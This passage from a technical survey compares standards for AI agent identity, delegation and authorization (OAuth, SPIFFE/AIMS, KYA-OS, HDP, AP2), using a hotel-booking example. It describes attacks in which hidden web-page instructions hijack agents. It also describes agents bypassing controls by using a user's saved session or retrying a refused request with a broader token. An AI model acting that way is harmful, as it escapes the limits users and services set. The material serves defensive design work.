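| A stolen token doesn't work for other software | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Keys change automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation reaches services promptly | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
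| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Software outside the model makes access decisions | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

Prakash's protocol builds on the Biscuit token format. OpenID Connect handles sign-in, SPIFFE gives identities to running software, and mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to a key that the token's holder must prove it has.

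No standard fully meets more than three of the eight requirements. Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts exist but that no standard combines them for delegation between agents. That seems right, but the individual scores are less reliable because they come from reading specifications, not from tests, and Dantuluri and Sundi invite readers to challenge them. The score for token exchange on tracing authority to a human is generous, because a server can omit every `act` claim and still follow the RFC. The scores for MCP are also inconsistent. One table shows partial support for key rotation and revocation but none for an audit log, while another shows partial support for an audit log but none for key rotation and revocation.

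Dantuluri and Sundi also used a mix of methods to assess agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the language model, and its default settings let the agent use tools outside its task. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen without running the same scenario, and assessed MCP from its specification. They found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen meet none of the eight requirements by default. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so this result shows how much they leave to developers.

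Dantuluri and Sundi also built and tested a broker that checks every tool call and issues a narrower token at each delegation. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised agent could perform an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 possible actions, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad token. The 8,100 figure follows from the test's design, since the shared token permitted every action. The tests used no live model, the authors have not released the code, and their employer, VotalAI, sells a product based on the same principles.

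The broker is good evidence that narrow tokens limit the damage when an agent goes beyond its task, though it can't help with bad choices inside the task.

Under the eight requirements, the person also doesn't need to know about the later agents or agree to them. Ana's single approval of the assistant would be enough to trace authority back to a human's grant, however many agents followed.

### Requiring a person at the end of the chain

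*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft, sets out ten requirements for delegation between companies but doesn't propose a mechanism. Under these requirements, the hotel should be able to verify, without contacting the assistant's company during the booking, that authority narrowed at each step and that no agent substituted another person for Ana. Reece finds that token exchange guarantees neither.

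Reece also separates what an agent may do from what its user is entitled to. A hotel agent with permission to cancel bookings might follow a malicious instruction to cancel a stranger's. Giving the agent exactly Ana's permissions would protect the stranger, but anyone who hijacked the agent could then do everything Ana can. Reece therefore wants the hotel to check both that the agent may cancel bookings and that the booking is Ana's.

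The most important requirement for oversight is approval at the moment of action. Ana's instruction "ask me before booking anything I can't cancel" would become part of the authority that the assistant passes on. Later agents could make the condition stricter but couldn't remove it, and a hotel that didn't recognise it would have to refuse the booking. An accountable person would have to approve that exact booking, and the approval would work only once. A refused attempt must not use up the approval. Otherwise, an attacker could keep submitting slightly wrong bookings, and Ana would have to approve the right one again each time.

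Reece includes reports from two other developers whose systems tie an approval to an exact action and accept it only once. Neither system carries the approval requirement through the whole delegation chain, and Reece suspects that today's token formats can't express it. Reece also reports having an implementation that covers all ten requirements but hasn't yet published the details.

The requirement also assumes that the agent has no other way to act. If the assistant runs on Ana's laptop under her own login, it could use her saved session on the hotel's website and bypass the token and any condition in it. Reece acknowledges that in this situation no record can prove that the approver was someone other than the agent.

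### Agents that Ana has never heard of

Most of these designs assume that when Ana approves her assistant, she also approves any agent it brings in, and any agents those bring in. No document states this as a rule. The designs imply it because each new token still identifies Ana as the person the work is for, and no exchange requires anyone to notify her.

The assistant may not know about the later agents either. The AIMS draft notes that a tool may itself be another AI agent and leaves communication between tools out of scope. A hotel search that involves four more agents may look to the assistant like a single tool call.

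The assumption is defensible. People who hire a travel agent don't expect to approve every booking firm it works with, and asking Ana about each new agent would add to consent fatigue. Limiting the assistant to agents she approved in advance would also make it much less useful, because it often can't predict which ones it will need.

But Ana could agree to the general arrangement without approving each agent. The consent page could tell her that the assistant may pass bookings to other companies, and let her limit how many companies are involved or how much they may spend. The authorization server could also notify her when a new company joins the chain. Neither measure needs new cryptography, but RFC 8693 and the chaining draft don't require them. Schwenkschuster and colleagues do recognise that differences between companies' privacy practices can leave users with little control over what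 data those companies share and with whom. They want the companies to check that their privacy policies agree.

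## What an agent's identifier identifies

The token that reaches the hotel identifies the booking agent by a web address. That address could stand for a company, a program the company wrote, or the one running copy that is handling Ana's trip. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session of the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups that discussed this ambiguity, because people who work on OAuth haven't always distinguished a piece of software from its individual running copies. If an attacker takes over one copy of the agent, the hotel can block just that copy only if the address identifies it. Otherwise, the hotel has to block everyone who books through the same company.

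### Agents as workloads

The AIMS draft starts from the premise that "agents are workloads". A workload is a running piece of software, such as the program that charges cards for the hotel. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that runs until either the language model or the agent's own code stops it. Companies already give workloads identifiers and credentials, so under this premise agents can use the same mechanisms without a new protocol.

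The draft describes an agent's work in six steps. A user appears in only two of them, to supply the task and to receive the result. Both steps are optional, and a scheduled job or another agent can take the user's place in either.

### The layers of AIMS

AIMS is a conceptual model, not a product. NIST uses the same term in an October 2026 blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The model has six layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. From the bottom up, they are:

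| Layer | What the July 2026 draft asks for | What it leaves to the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | Exactly one WIMSE identifier for each agent | How to name agents |
| Credentials | A cryptographic link between the identifier and a key, with an expiry time | The format, the lifetime and how to protect the key |
| Provisioning | Automatic issue and renewal, after checks on the agent and its environment | Which checks to run |
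| Authentication | Proof of identity when connecting or with each message | Which method to use |
| Authorization | OAuth access tokens | Which grants to use and when to ask a user |
| Monitoring | Enough information to reconstruct what an agent did, and a response to security warnings | How long to keep records |

Policy and compliance apply to every layer, but the draft leaves policy formats and compliance criteria out of scope. The WIMSE group's version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, may change any of these rules.

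A WIMSE identifier is an address that is unique within a trust domain, a set of systems that rely on the same authority for their identities. The most established kind comes from SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). The hotel agent's identifier might be `spiffe://travel.example/hotel-agent`, where `travel.example` is the trust domain and `/hotel-agent` is a path the domain's operator chose. Any program could send that text, so the agent also needs a credential to show that the identifier is its own.

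Suppose the search company starts a new copy of its agent at three in the morning to handle Ana's request. The copy could get its credential like this:

1. A provisioning service gathers facts about the new program, such as which platform it runs on and whether its code matches an approved version.
2. The service compares these facts with the company's rules. If they pass, it issues a signed credential that links the identifier to the agent's public key.
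3. The agent proves to other services that it holds the matching private key.
4. Before the credential expires, the provisioning service issues a new one, which gives it a chance to repeat the checks.

No person takes part in provisioning, which the draft specifies must "operate autonomously". The human decision happened earlier, when someone wrote the rules. The draft also recommends short-lived credentials, but doesn't specify how long they should last. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential and reduce the company's need to revoke credentials one by one.

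The checks in the first two steps can be strict or very loose. Kasselman and colleagues accept evidence from secure hardware, but they also accept "operator assertions", which are the operator's own word. A single check may be enough where the risk is low. Two agents with equally valid credentials may therefore have passed very different checks. The hotel can see that difference only if the credentials include the evidence, which they don't have to do.

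In the third step, the agent can present a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection to the hotel. But a proxy between them often ends that connection and opens another, so the hotel doesn't receive the agent's certificate. The agent can instead sign each request, and the signature still reaches the hotel through the proxy. An attacker might copy a signed request and send it again, so the hotel also has to check that the request hasn't expired or been received before. SPIFFE also has a simpler credential that, like an API key, works for anyone who presents it, but it expires much sooner.

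### What the credential proves

If the request passes all these checks, the hotel can be confident that the program sending it controls a particular key and that `travel.example` linked that key to the agent's identifier. The checks provide much better evidence than an API key does, but they cover very little of what determines whether the agent will book a good room.

Kasselman and colleagues treat the language model as a separate service that the agent calls. The agent's identifier therefore covers the code around the model but not the model itself, even though the model makes most of the choices. Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* that a credential stays valid if the operator replaces the model. A user could approve an assistant in March and by June be using a quite different one with the same name and permissions.

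Sweeney's protocol has a field for the model's name, but the agent fills it in, so Sweeney advises services to treat it as a hint, not proof. Checks on the running environment could help confirm which model is in use if the model runs on the same machine as the agent. If the agent calls another company's model over the internet, a check on the agent's code may show which model the code requests, but it can't show which model produces the response.

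The agent's instructions can also change while its identifier stays the same. Its operator can rewrite them, and any web page the agent reads may add more. A valid credential also does not show how often the agent books the wrong dates. Similarly, a shop's website certificate shows that a customer has reached the right website, but not that the shop is honest.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

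The AIMS rule that keeps an agent's credentials away from the language model also covers any other credentials that the agent's tools and services may need. In a typical design, the model writes the call, such as a hotel booking for three nights, and ordinary code adds the access token and sends the request. If a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to reveal the token, the model can't follow it because it doesn't have the token.

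Kasselman and colleagues also want the rule to stop the model from using credentials, but it is less effective at this. The code attaches the token to whatever call the model writes, so a manipulated model can still book the wrong room with a valid token. Other software has to check the call itself. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), several organisations, including Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, told NIST that agents need at least one layer of such checks that runs outside the model and follows fixed rules.

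The rule is also hard to follow when an agent has wide access to a computer. A coding agent that can open any file on Ana's laptop can open one that contains a key, and the key becomes part of the text the model reads. The draft doesn't explain how to prevent this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya et al., 2025) notes that agents that operate a browser or screen directly bypass the usual authorization controls. Such an agent can use Ana's saved session without seeing a credential.

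Sweeney goes further than AIMS and keeps the user's tokens away from the entire agent. A "delegation server" stores them, makes each call itself and returns only the response. An attacker who hijacks the agent finds none of Ana's tokens there and can do only what the agent's current delegation permits. But the delegation server holds tokens for all its users, so a break-in there would do far more damage than one at a single agent.

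### When no user appears

Some agents don't act for a customer like Ana. The search company might run one that downloads hotel prices every night. OAuth's client credentials grant exists for this kind of work. The agent identifies itself to the authorization server, which applies its operator's policy and returns an access token without using a browser or asking a user for consent.

AIMS permits this grant as long as the agent authenticates with the kind of credential described above instead of a long-lived secret. It also permits another grant, in which a signed statement identifies the agent itself as the subject, whereas the subject of the delegated tokens in the hotel booking is Ana.

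Giving an agent its own identity is often more honest than having it impersonate an employee. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, a 2026 position paper by Kalyanasundaram, gives the example of an agent that queries a company's data warehouse with its own permissions.

South and colleagues describe agents that alternate between acting independently and acting for a user. The hotel agent might use its own token to compare prices and a token that identifies Ana to book the room. If the hotel refused a request under Ana's token, the agent could try again with its own, which may permit more. Kasselman and colleagues expect an agent that acts for a user to have that user's delegation, but the agent's software determines which token it presents. The hotel can see which token it received, but not whether the agent should have used that one.

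Someone at the search company decided that the nightly agent should have access to the hotel's prices, but neither grant records who. The July draft doesn't require an operator to name an accountable person for each agent. Its minimum audit record includes the user or system an agent acted for, but only "when present". The draft comes closest to such a requirement in its compliance section, which recommends "accountable governance", subject to each company's business needs.

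One reason to leave a person's name out of a technical standard is that no protocol can check whether that person still works at the company or has any power over the agent. Another is that the hotel will usually want to deal with the company, which it can normally find from the trust domain. Knowing the company is enough for recovering money, but it is less useful if the agent starts making thousands of requests at night. The hotel then needs to reach someone who can switch the agent off, and the company may not have given anyone that job.

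### First-class identities with an owner

Many people who work on digital identity want agents to be "first-class" identities, each with its own entry in the directory an organisation uses to manage employees' accounts. NIST wrote in August that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Under this wording, an agent could be tied to a system and not to any person.

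The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) likewise requires organisations to treat agents as distinct identities with their own governance and accountability. The Technology Policy Institute found similar views in filings from Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson, among others. Some of these companies sell the products that would manage the new identities, which is a reason not to count their agreement as independent support.

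Kalyanasundaram, who works at the identity software company WSO2, is stricter about tying agents to people. The paper's two "non-negotiable" rules are that every agent has a unique identity and a "liable owner". The organisation names the owner when it registers the agent and checks from time to time that the agent still has one. When it retires the agent, it also removes the identities of any sub-agents. SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts, could store the owner's name and the model's version as extra fields.

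This is compatible with AIMS. Kalyanasundaram calls workload identity "a natural foundation" but thinks it is better at showing which service is making a request than on whose behalf the service is acting. Tokens that identify both the user and the agent can fill that gap. The paper's main addition is the owner, which is an improvement for agents that work without a user because there is somebody to ask.

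But the owner can be a team, so the record may not lead to any particular person. One person may also own too many agents to supervise. Kalyanasundaram cites an industry estimate that non-human identities outnumber human ones by 144 to 1. Most of these are simpler things than agents, such as API keys, and one person can manage many of those. An agent needs more supervision because it may do something different each time it runs.

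The scheme also works less well outside organisations. Ana has no directory at home. If Ana is her assistant's owner, she becomes answerable for software whose model and instructions she can't inspect. If the owner is the company that runs the assistant, millions of assistants have the same owner, so knowing the owner is hardly more informative than knowing the trust domain.

NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked what information an agent's identity needs to include and whether that information should stay fixed or change with each task. It also asked whether to tie an identity to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries.

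### Agents too short-lived to register

Keeping an owner on file for every agent is practical only if agents last long enough to be registered. Sweeney argues that many don't, because software creates them on demand, often several for one user, and they disappear when the work is done. In OAuth, a client normally registers before it requests access, and in SPIFFE, an administrator sets up identities. Sweeney thinks existing forms of delegation don't fit these agents either, because OAuth consent needs a browser and token exchange doesn't guarantee attenuation.

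Under Sweeney's protocol, an agent creates a pair of keys when it starts and computes its identifier from the public key. The delegation server MUST NOT reject an identifier because it is new, and an agent SHOULD create new keys for each session.

An identifier alone gives the agent no permissions. Ana sets policies in advance, and if an agent asks for more than those policies allow, the server sends a CIBA request to her phone. The server then issues a token that lasts an hour at most, with 15 minutes recommended. Each token refers to a record of Ana's consent, which the server must keep for at least 90 days.

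Sweeney overstates the registration problem. MCP's metadata documents already let an assistant skip registration. An administrator has to set up SPIFFE, but it can then issue credentials to new workloads automatically, which is why the AIMS draft recommends it. Sweeney's argument is stronger when a short-lived agent contacts a company outside its own trust domain, because a metadata document identifies the assistant's software but not the individual copy.

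Anyone can create such an identifier, including an attacker's agent, so all it proves is that the same key signed two messages. The agent may state who operates it, but this is optional and self-reported. The server must ask Ana again if the stated operator changes, but a change of model isn't one of the listed reasons to ask again.

Sweeney defines the party who grants authority as a human user, so every delegation begins with a person, which is stricter than AIMS. Here that person is Ana, the customer who consented. After a bad booking, it may be easier to find her than the company whose agent made the mistake.

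| Approach | What the identifier refers to | Who vouches for it | Where a person appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS | A running program in a trust domain | The trust domain's provisioning service | In the token, if the agent acts for a user |
| Kalyanasundaram | An agent in an organisation's directory | The organisation | As the owner, unless the owner is a team |
| Sweeney | The holder of a newly created key | Nobody | As the user who consents |

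Carleton's adaptation of AIMS falls between these approaches. A platform that hosts many agents vouches for each of them, so a service has to establish trust with the platform's issuer only once. Each agent's identifier is opaque, meaning it reveals nothing by itself. The platform never reassigns an identifier to another agent, so old records can't start pointing to the wrong agent.

### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

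Identifying agents more reliably can make it easier to identify the people who use them. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information. But if several companies see the same identifier, they or a data broker could link what each of them knows about the person.

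The AIMS draft has some protection against this. It recommends minimizing personal information in tokens, and operators MUST ensure that a user's identity doesn't reach unrelated services. But it also requires each agent to have one stable identifier, so that permissions and audit records can refer to it. If Ana is the only person who uses a particular agent, its identifier is also a label for her, even when no token contains her name.

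The search company could avoid this by giving every copy of its agent the same identifier. Ana would then share that identifier with thousands of other customers, but the hotel couldn't single out a copy that an attacker had taken over. The draft requires a unique identifier for every agent but doesn't specify whether a thousand copies of one program count as one agent or a thousand.

Using new keys for each session, as Sweeney recommends, would make it harder for other companies to link Ana's activities. But the delegation server makes her agents' calls, so its operator could see every service they use. Similarly, outsiders learn nothing from an opaque identifier like Carleton's, but the platform may still be able to look up the customer.

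Flanagan points out that a service can often check that an agent has permission without knowing who gave it. For example, a website that only quotes prices doesn't need a person's name, though a hotel needs its guests' names. But Flanagan's main reason for identifying agents is to work out who is liable when something goes wrong. An opaque identifier that the operator can trace after a dispute seems a reasonable compromise, if the operator keeps good records and doesn't sell them.

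### Identity and intent

The agent's identifier doesn't help the hotel work out what Ana wanted. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it. An agent that follows a hidden instruction on a web page still has its real credential and passes every identity check. Filings that the Technology Policy Institute summarised cite attacks of this kind that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

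Some commenters therefore asked NIST for more than identity. Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to a human's declared intention. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two coalitions want a clear distinction between what the human intended and what the agent did. Both ideas depend on turning Ana's sentence into something software can check, which no standard yet does reliably.

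Identity is more useful after an agent has made a mistake. If the agent books a room an hour from Ana's meeting, the hotel can trace the request to `travel.example`, complain to the company that runs it, and refuse that agent's next booking.

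## Signed credentials as proof of a person's authority

Even if the hotel knows that `travel.example` runs the booking agent, it still needs evidence that Ana wants a room. In OAuth, an authorization server provides that evidence with a token. Several newer protocols use a verifiable credential instead, a signed statement that the agent carries and shows to each service that needs it.

### Issuers, holders and verifiers

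In W3C's credential model, an issuer signs a statement, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it. For example, a university could issue Ana a degree certificate that she keeps on her phone and shows to an employer, who can check the signature without contacting the university. In the hotel booking, the issuer would be Ana or a service working for her, the holder would be the hotel agent, and the verifier would be the hotel. The statement might be that this agent may book a room for Ana until Friday.

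To check the signature, the hotel needs the issuer's public key. W3C's decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are one way to find it. Software looks up the identifier and gets a DID document. IETF's *MCP Agent DID Framework* (2026) defines this as a document containing public keys and the addresses of services.

The many kinds of DID differ in how much they depend on anyone else. Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* compares two. A `did:key` identifier comes from the public key itself, so nobody has to publish anything, but replacing the key means getting a new identifier. A `did:web` identifier points to a file on a web domain, so the domain's owner can change the key and keep the identifier. That suits companies better, but anyone who takes over the domain can also change the key.

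The main difference from OAuth is supposed to be that the hotel can check a credential without contacting the server that issued it. OAuth already partly allows this, since the tokens in the hotel booking were signed JSON Web Tokens, which a service can check with a stored public key. And checking a credential from an issuer that uses `did:web` requires fetching a file from the issuer's domain, at least the first time.

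The bigger difference is that Ana's assistant can present a credential to a hotel that has never heard of the assistant, while an OAuth service accepts tokens meant for that service from authorization servers it already knows. IETF's *AuthZ Sharing for Agents*, an Internet-Draft from August 2026, argues that automatic client registration and token exchange assume a single domain or a relationship set up in advance. It proposes adding W3C credentials to the kind of metadata document that MCP clients already use. But a credential can't show by itself whether Ana has since withdrawn it, so issuers publish status lists for that.

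### A delegation credential for the hotel agent

KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System") is a protocol that applies this model to agents. Vouched, an identity verification company, began work on it in 2025 under the name MCP-I and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) in March 2026. DIF's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced the new name in April, and version 1.0.0 followed about four months after the donation.

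Suppose the hotel's MCP server uses KYA-OS. Any agent can search for rooms, but the hotel has marked its booking tool as protected. When the hotel agent calls that tool, the server rejects the call and returns a link to a consent page. Ana opens the link, sees which agent is requesting which scopes, and approves. The approval creates a delegation credential, and the agent calls the tool again. W3C's minutes of *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) record Dylan Hobbs, the protocol's author, demonstrating this flow with an online shop, where browsing for a hammer worked immediately but buying one needed approval.

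The credential names the agent's DID, the permitted scopes and an expiry date. It can also restrict when, how often and from which internet addresses the agent may use it. A scope such as `payment:create` permits only the exact action it names. The sample credential in Vouched's *Managing Delegations* lasts seven days.

To use the credential, the agent also signs a proof for each request. The proof includes the agent's DID, the delegation and scope it relies on, and a number that works only once. The proof typically expires after five minutes.

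| What the hotel checks | What this prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The credential's signature, from an issuer the hotel trusts | A forged or altered permission |
| The expiry date and revocation status | Use of an old or withdrawn permission |
| The scope | Use of the permission for something else |
| A fresh proof, signed with the agent's key | Use of a stolen credential or a copied request |

The last check improves on ordinary access tokens, but only if the hotel requires it. Vouched's sample labels the credential "Bearer", OAuth's term for a token that works for anyone who has it.

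It is less clear who signs the credential. Keisner and Hobbs's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* describes the user as its issuer, but in the demonstration the user only clicked a button. Hobbs told the W3C group that the credential ties one party to the agent and the other to the server, which suggests that the server signs it. If so, the signature is evidence that the server recorded the user's click, much like the consent record in the Liu drafts.

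The limits are also broad. In the code example in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *KYA-OS*, a shop's checkout tool requires the scope `cart:write`, which doesn't specify an item or a price. Hobbs said an agent can reuse a delegation after the user has approved it. So if Ana approves one room, the agent could book another the next day unless the credential has a usage limit.

KYA-OS also has rules for when one agent delegates to another, as Ana's assistant did with the hotel agent. An agent may pass on only a subset of its own permissions, and revoking one delegation invalidates every delegation that depends on it. But Vouched warns that its product checks only the last delegation in the chain. A hotel using that product could confirm that the assistant had delegated to the hotel agent, but not that Ana had delegated anything to the assistant.

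Vouched also acknowledges that it holds the private keys of the agents it hosts, so a valid proof from one of these agents shows that either the agent or Vouched signed it. The specification requires agents to generate their own keys, and an implementation that holds an agent's private key doesn't conform.

A service can adopt KYA-OS at one of three levels. At Level 1, it can keep using older identifiers, and it doesn't have to verify the delegation credential with each request until Level 2. This makes the protocol easier to adopt, but a hotel could advertise support for KYA-OS without ever checking Ana's delegation.

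### A record that grows with each agent

KYA-OS credentials are permissions that a service can enforce. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) instead proposes a token, Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), that mainly serves as a record. It starts with an entry for the person who authorised the task. One field holds that person's intent in ordinary language, so Ana's own words, "arrange my trip, keep it under 900 euros", could accompany the task. Other fields list the permitted tools and limit how many times agents may pass the task on. The issuer signs all of this.

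Each agent that takes on the task then adds an entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it plans to do. A new signature covers that entry, every earlier entry and the issuer's original signature. Changing an entry therefore invalidates its signature and all later ones. Token exchange instead produces a new token at each step.

A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the time and an identifier for the current session. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten entries takes less than two milliseconds. However, the issuer and the agents' software agree on the session identifier separately, before the task starts. That is easy inside one company, but someone would have to send the identifier to an outside verifier such as the hotel.

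Version 0.1 also uses the issuer's key for every signature, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded a step but doesn't prove that the named agent took it. The chain protects its older entries better than its newest ones. If an intermediary removed the last two entries, the rest would still pass all seven of Dalugoda's checks, because no earlier signature covers a later entry.

HDP doesn't enforce anything. If the hotel agent booked a €4,000 suite, the token would remain valid and would show that Ana had asked for something under €900. That record would help her in a dispute, but it wouldn't stop the booking unless other software compared the booking with her request. Dalugoda acknowledges this, and also that an agent could write a misleading summary. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft.

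### Paying while the user is away

Signed credentials have the most industry support in payments. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The first version covered purchases made with the user present, and the current version, 0.2, adds purchases made when the user is absent.

AP2 calls its signed statements mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, with limits but no final purchase, or closed, with one exact purchase. If Ana is present, she approves the closed mandates, so she sees the room and the price. If she is going to be asleep, she approves open mandates in advance:

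1. The assistant drafts an open Checkout Mandate and an open Payment Mandate. It has to tell Ana what it thinks she wants it to buy.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her wallet app, shows her the mandates. She approves them with a fingerprint or something similar, and the trusted surface has them signed. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
3. At three in the morning, the assistant finds a room. The hotel signs a checkout with the details and the price.
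4. The assistant signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which supplies Ana's card details, checks the payment against her limits. The hotel checks the room against them. The hotel's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout.

So Ana signs the limits, or has them signed for her, and the agent signs the purchase. The limits in her open Checkout Mandate might look like this:

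```json
"constraints": [
  { "type": "checkout.allowed_merchants",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "hotel_1", "name": "Hotel Example" } ] },
  { "type": "checkout.line_items",
    "items": [ { "id": "room", "quantity": 1,
      "acceptable_items": [
        { "id": "SGL-FLEX", "title": "Single, free cancellation" },
        { "id": "DBL-FLEX", "title": "Double, free cancellation" } ] } ] }
]
```

The Payment Mandate could add a maximum of €540, a list of permitted cards and a deadline. The agent may then choose either room, pay any price up to the maximum and decide when to buy. If the hotel sells its non-refundable rate under a different product code, the agent can't buy the €535 room, because that code isn't on Ana's list. Together, these limits serve Ana better than any scope could.

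But the assistant has to know the product codes before Ana goes to bed, and none of the limits defined in version 0.2 covers the dates of a stay or the distance to a meeting. One of AP2's own examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage". No defined limit covers that either, so the agent would have to turn it into a list of seats. Developers can define new types of limit, but merchants have to support them. The documentation also defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents but gives `100.50` as an example, an ambiguity that could change a limit by a factor of 100.

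AP2 can also cap the total spent over several payments, since the credential provider can keep a running total. This would be useful for Ana's €900 limit, which no single merchant can enforce. However, the rule for listing items doesn't let the agent split one open Checkout Mandate across several checkouts, so that rule doesn't suit a trip with a train from one company and a room from another.

The agent's ordinary code has to prevent it from using the same open mandate for two rooms. Credential providers and payment processors MAY reject overlapping purchases but don't have to.

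AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope, so either Ana's assistant would have to pay the hotel itself or Ana would have to approve mandates that contain the hotel agent's key.

A merchant or credential provider can require Ana's approval by returning an `unresolved_constraint` error. The purchase then waits until she approves the closed mandates. This resembles the transaction challenge and has the same weakness, which is that the hotel has little reason to wake a customer who is about to pay.

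#### Whose signature it is

AP2 describes two ways to sign a mandate. In the "User Credential" model, a bank or another issuer gives Ana a credential that she keeps in a wallet, and the wallet signs with her key. In the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the assistant's provider shows her the mandate and signs with the provider's key. The sample open mandates use a key labelled `agent-provider-key-1`.

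The second model is easier for Ana, who needs no wallet, but the signature is weaker evidence of her approval because it comes from the company whose agent made the purchase. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key away from the agent and bars language models from running the trusted surface. Those rules protect against a hijacked agent, but not against a company with a careless or misleading approval screen. A single company may also play all five of AP2's main roles, and would then be checking its own work.

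#### Who hosts AP2

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. In April 2026, the alliance assigned AP2 and Mastercard's related framework, Verifiable Intent, to a payments working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance, 2026). The group is still developing the specifications, so AP2 version 0.2 is not yet a FIDO standard.

### What W3C has standardised

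Neither KYA-OS nor AP2 is a W3C standard, although KYA-OS uses W3C's credentials. AP2 uses a signed format called SD-JWT, which comes from the IETF. W3C's own work is mostly on the general building blocks:

| W3C group | Output | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralized Identifier Working Group | Decentralized Identifiers 1.0 | Recommendation (2022) |
| Decentralized Identifier Working Group | DID Resolution 1.0 | Working-group draft, at the Candidate Recommendation stage in August 2026 |
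| Verifiable Credentials Working Group | Verifiable Credentials Data Model 2.0 | Recommendation (2025) |
| Credentials Community Group | Early work on credentials, some of which moves to the working group | Community-group reports |
| AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Proposals for how agents find and communicate with each other | Community-group reports |

DID Resolution specifies how software looks up an identifier. It needs two independent implementations of every feature before it can become a standard, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). W3C community groups can publish reports but not Recommendations.

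W3C's Recommendations weren't written with AI agents in mind. At the April meeting where Hobbs presented KYA-OS, two participants agreed that the Verifiable Credentials Working Group had no agent use cases yet. One of them, Manu Sporny, invited Hobbs and a colleague to present their work there. Sporny also said that KYA-OS handles delegation differently from the community's own earlier work, and that its examples used old cryptographic methods that shouldn't be used in production. Hobbs was unsure how fast organisations were moving to version 2 of the credential standard, and had used version 1 to make KYA-OS easier to adopt.

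### Signatures and understanding

A valid signature shows that someone or something used a key. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can sign correctly while acting outside its purpose, or on details that differ from the ones a person approved. They work at ChainIT, which sells a system to address this problem. They propose computing a short code from the exact payee, amount, currency and other details, and tying the person's approval to that code. If anyone changes the destination account afterwards, the code no longer matches.

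This solves the problem of altered details, but a person can still misread the screen, and the screen itself can be wrong. In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent sends one object with the text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates to sign. The wallet has to make sure they match. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could show Ana €150 and get her signature on €1,500.

AP2's design answers this objection well because it doesn't rely on the agent understanding Ana. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits then cap how much money a bad choice can lose. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, adds that a signed mandate is a "durable record of consent", unlike a click that is recorded only in one company's logs. Both points hold for prices and merchants, but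 neither helps much if Ana approved the limits without reading them. AP2's promise of proof of the user's intent goes too far, because a mandate proves only which limits somebody's key signed.

### Keeping the keys safe

If Ana signs with her own key, she has to protect it. Someone who steals her phone and can unlock it could sign mandates that look exactly like hers. AP2's documentation calls its evidence "non-repudiable", meaning that the signer can't later deny it, which is a problem for a customer whose key was stolen. If she used a `did:key` identifier, she would also need a new one.

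The usual reply is that phones already manage people's private keys well, which is convincing for phones with secure hardware. Passkeys are private keys that people unlock with a fingerprint and rarely think about, and AP2 mentions them as a possible future way to sign mandates. The reply is less convincing for an agent, which needs its own key and somewhere to keep it. At the W3C meeting, Mahmoud Alkhraishi, who chairs the group, asked where agents would store their keys and credentials and couldn't find an answer in the KYA-OS specification. Hobbs called this a good point and hoped the major model companies would do more.

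Few agents signed anything until recently. Dalugoda cites a 2025 index of 30 deployed agent systems, in which only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

### Which issuers to trust

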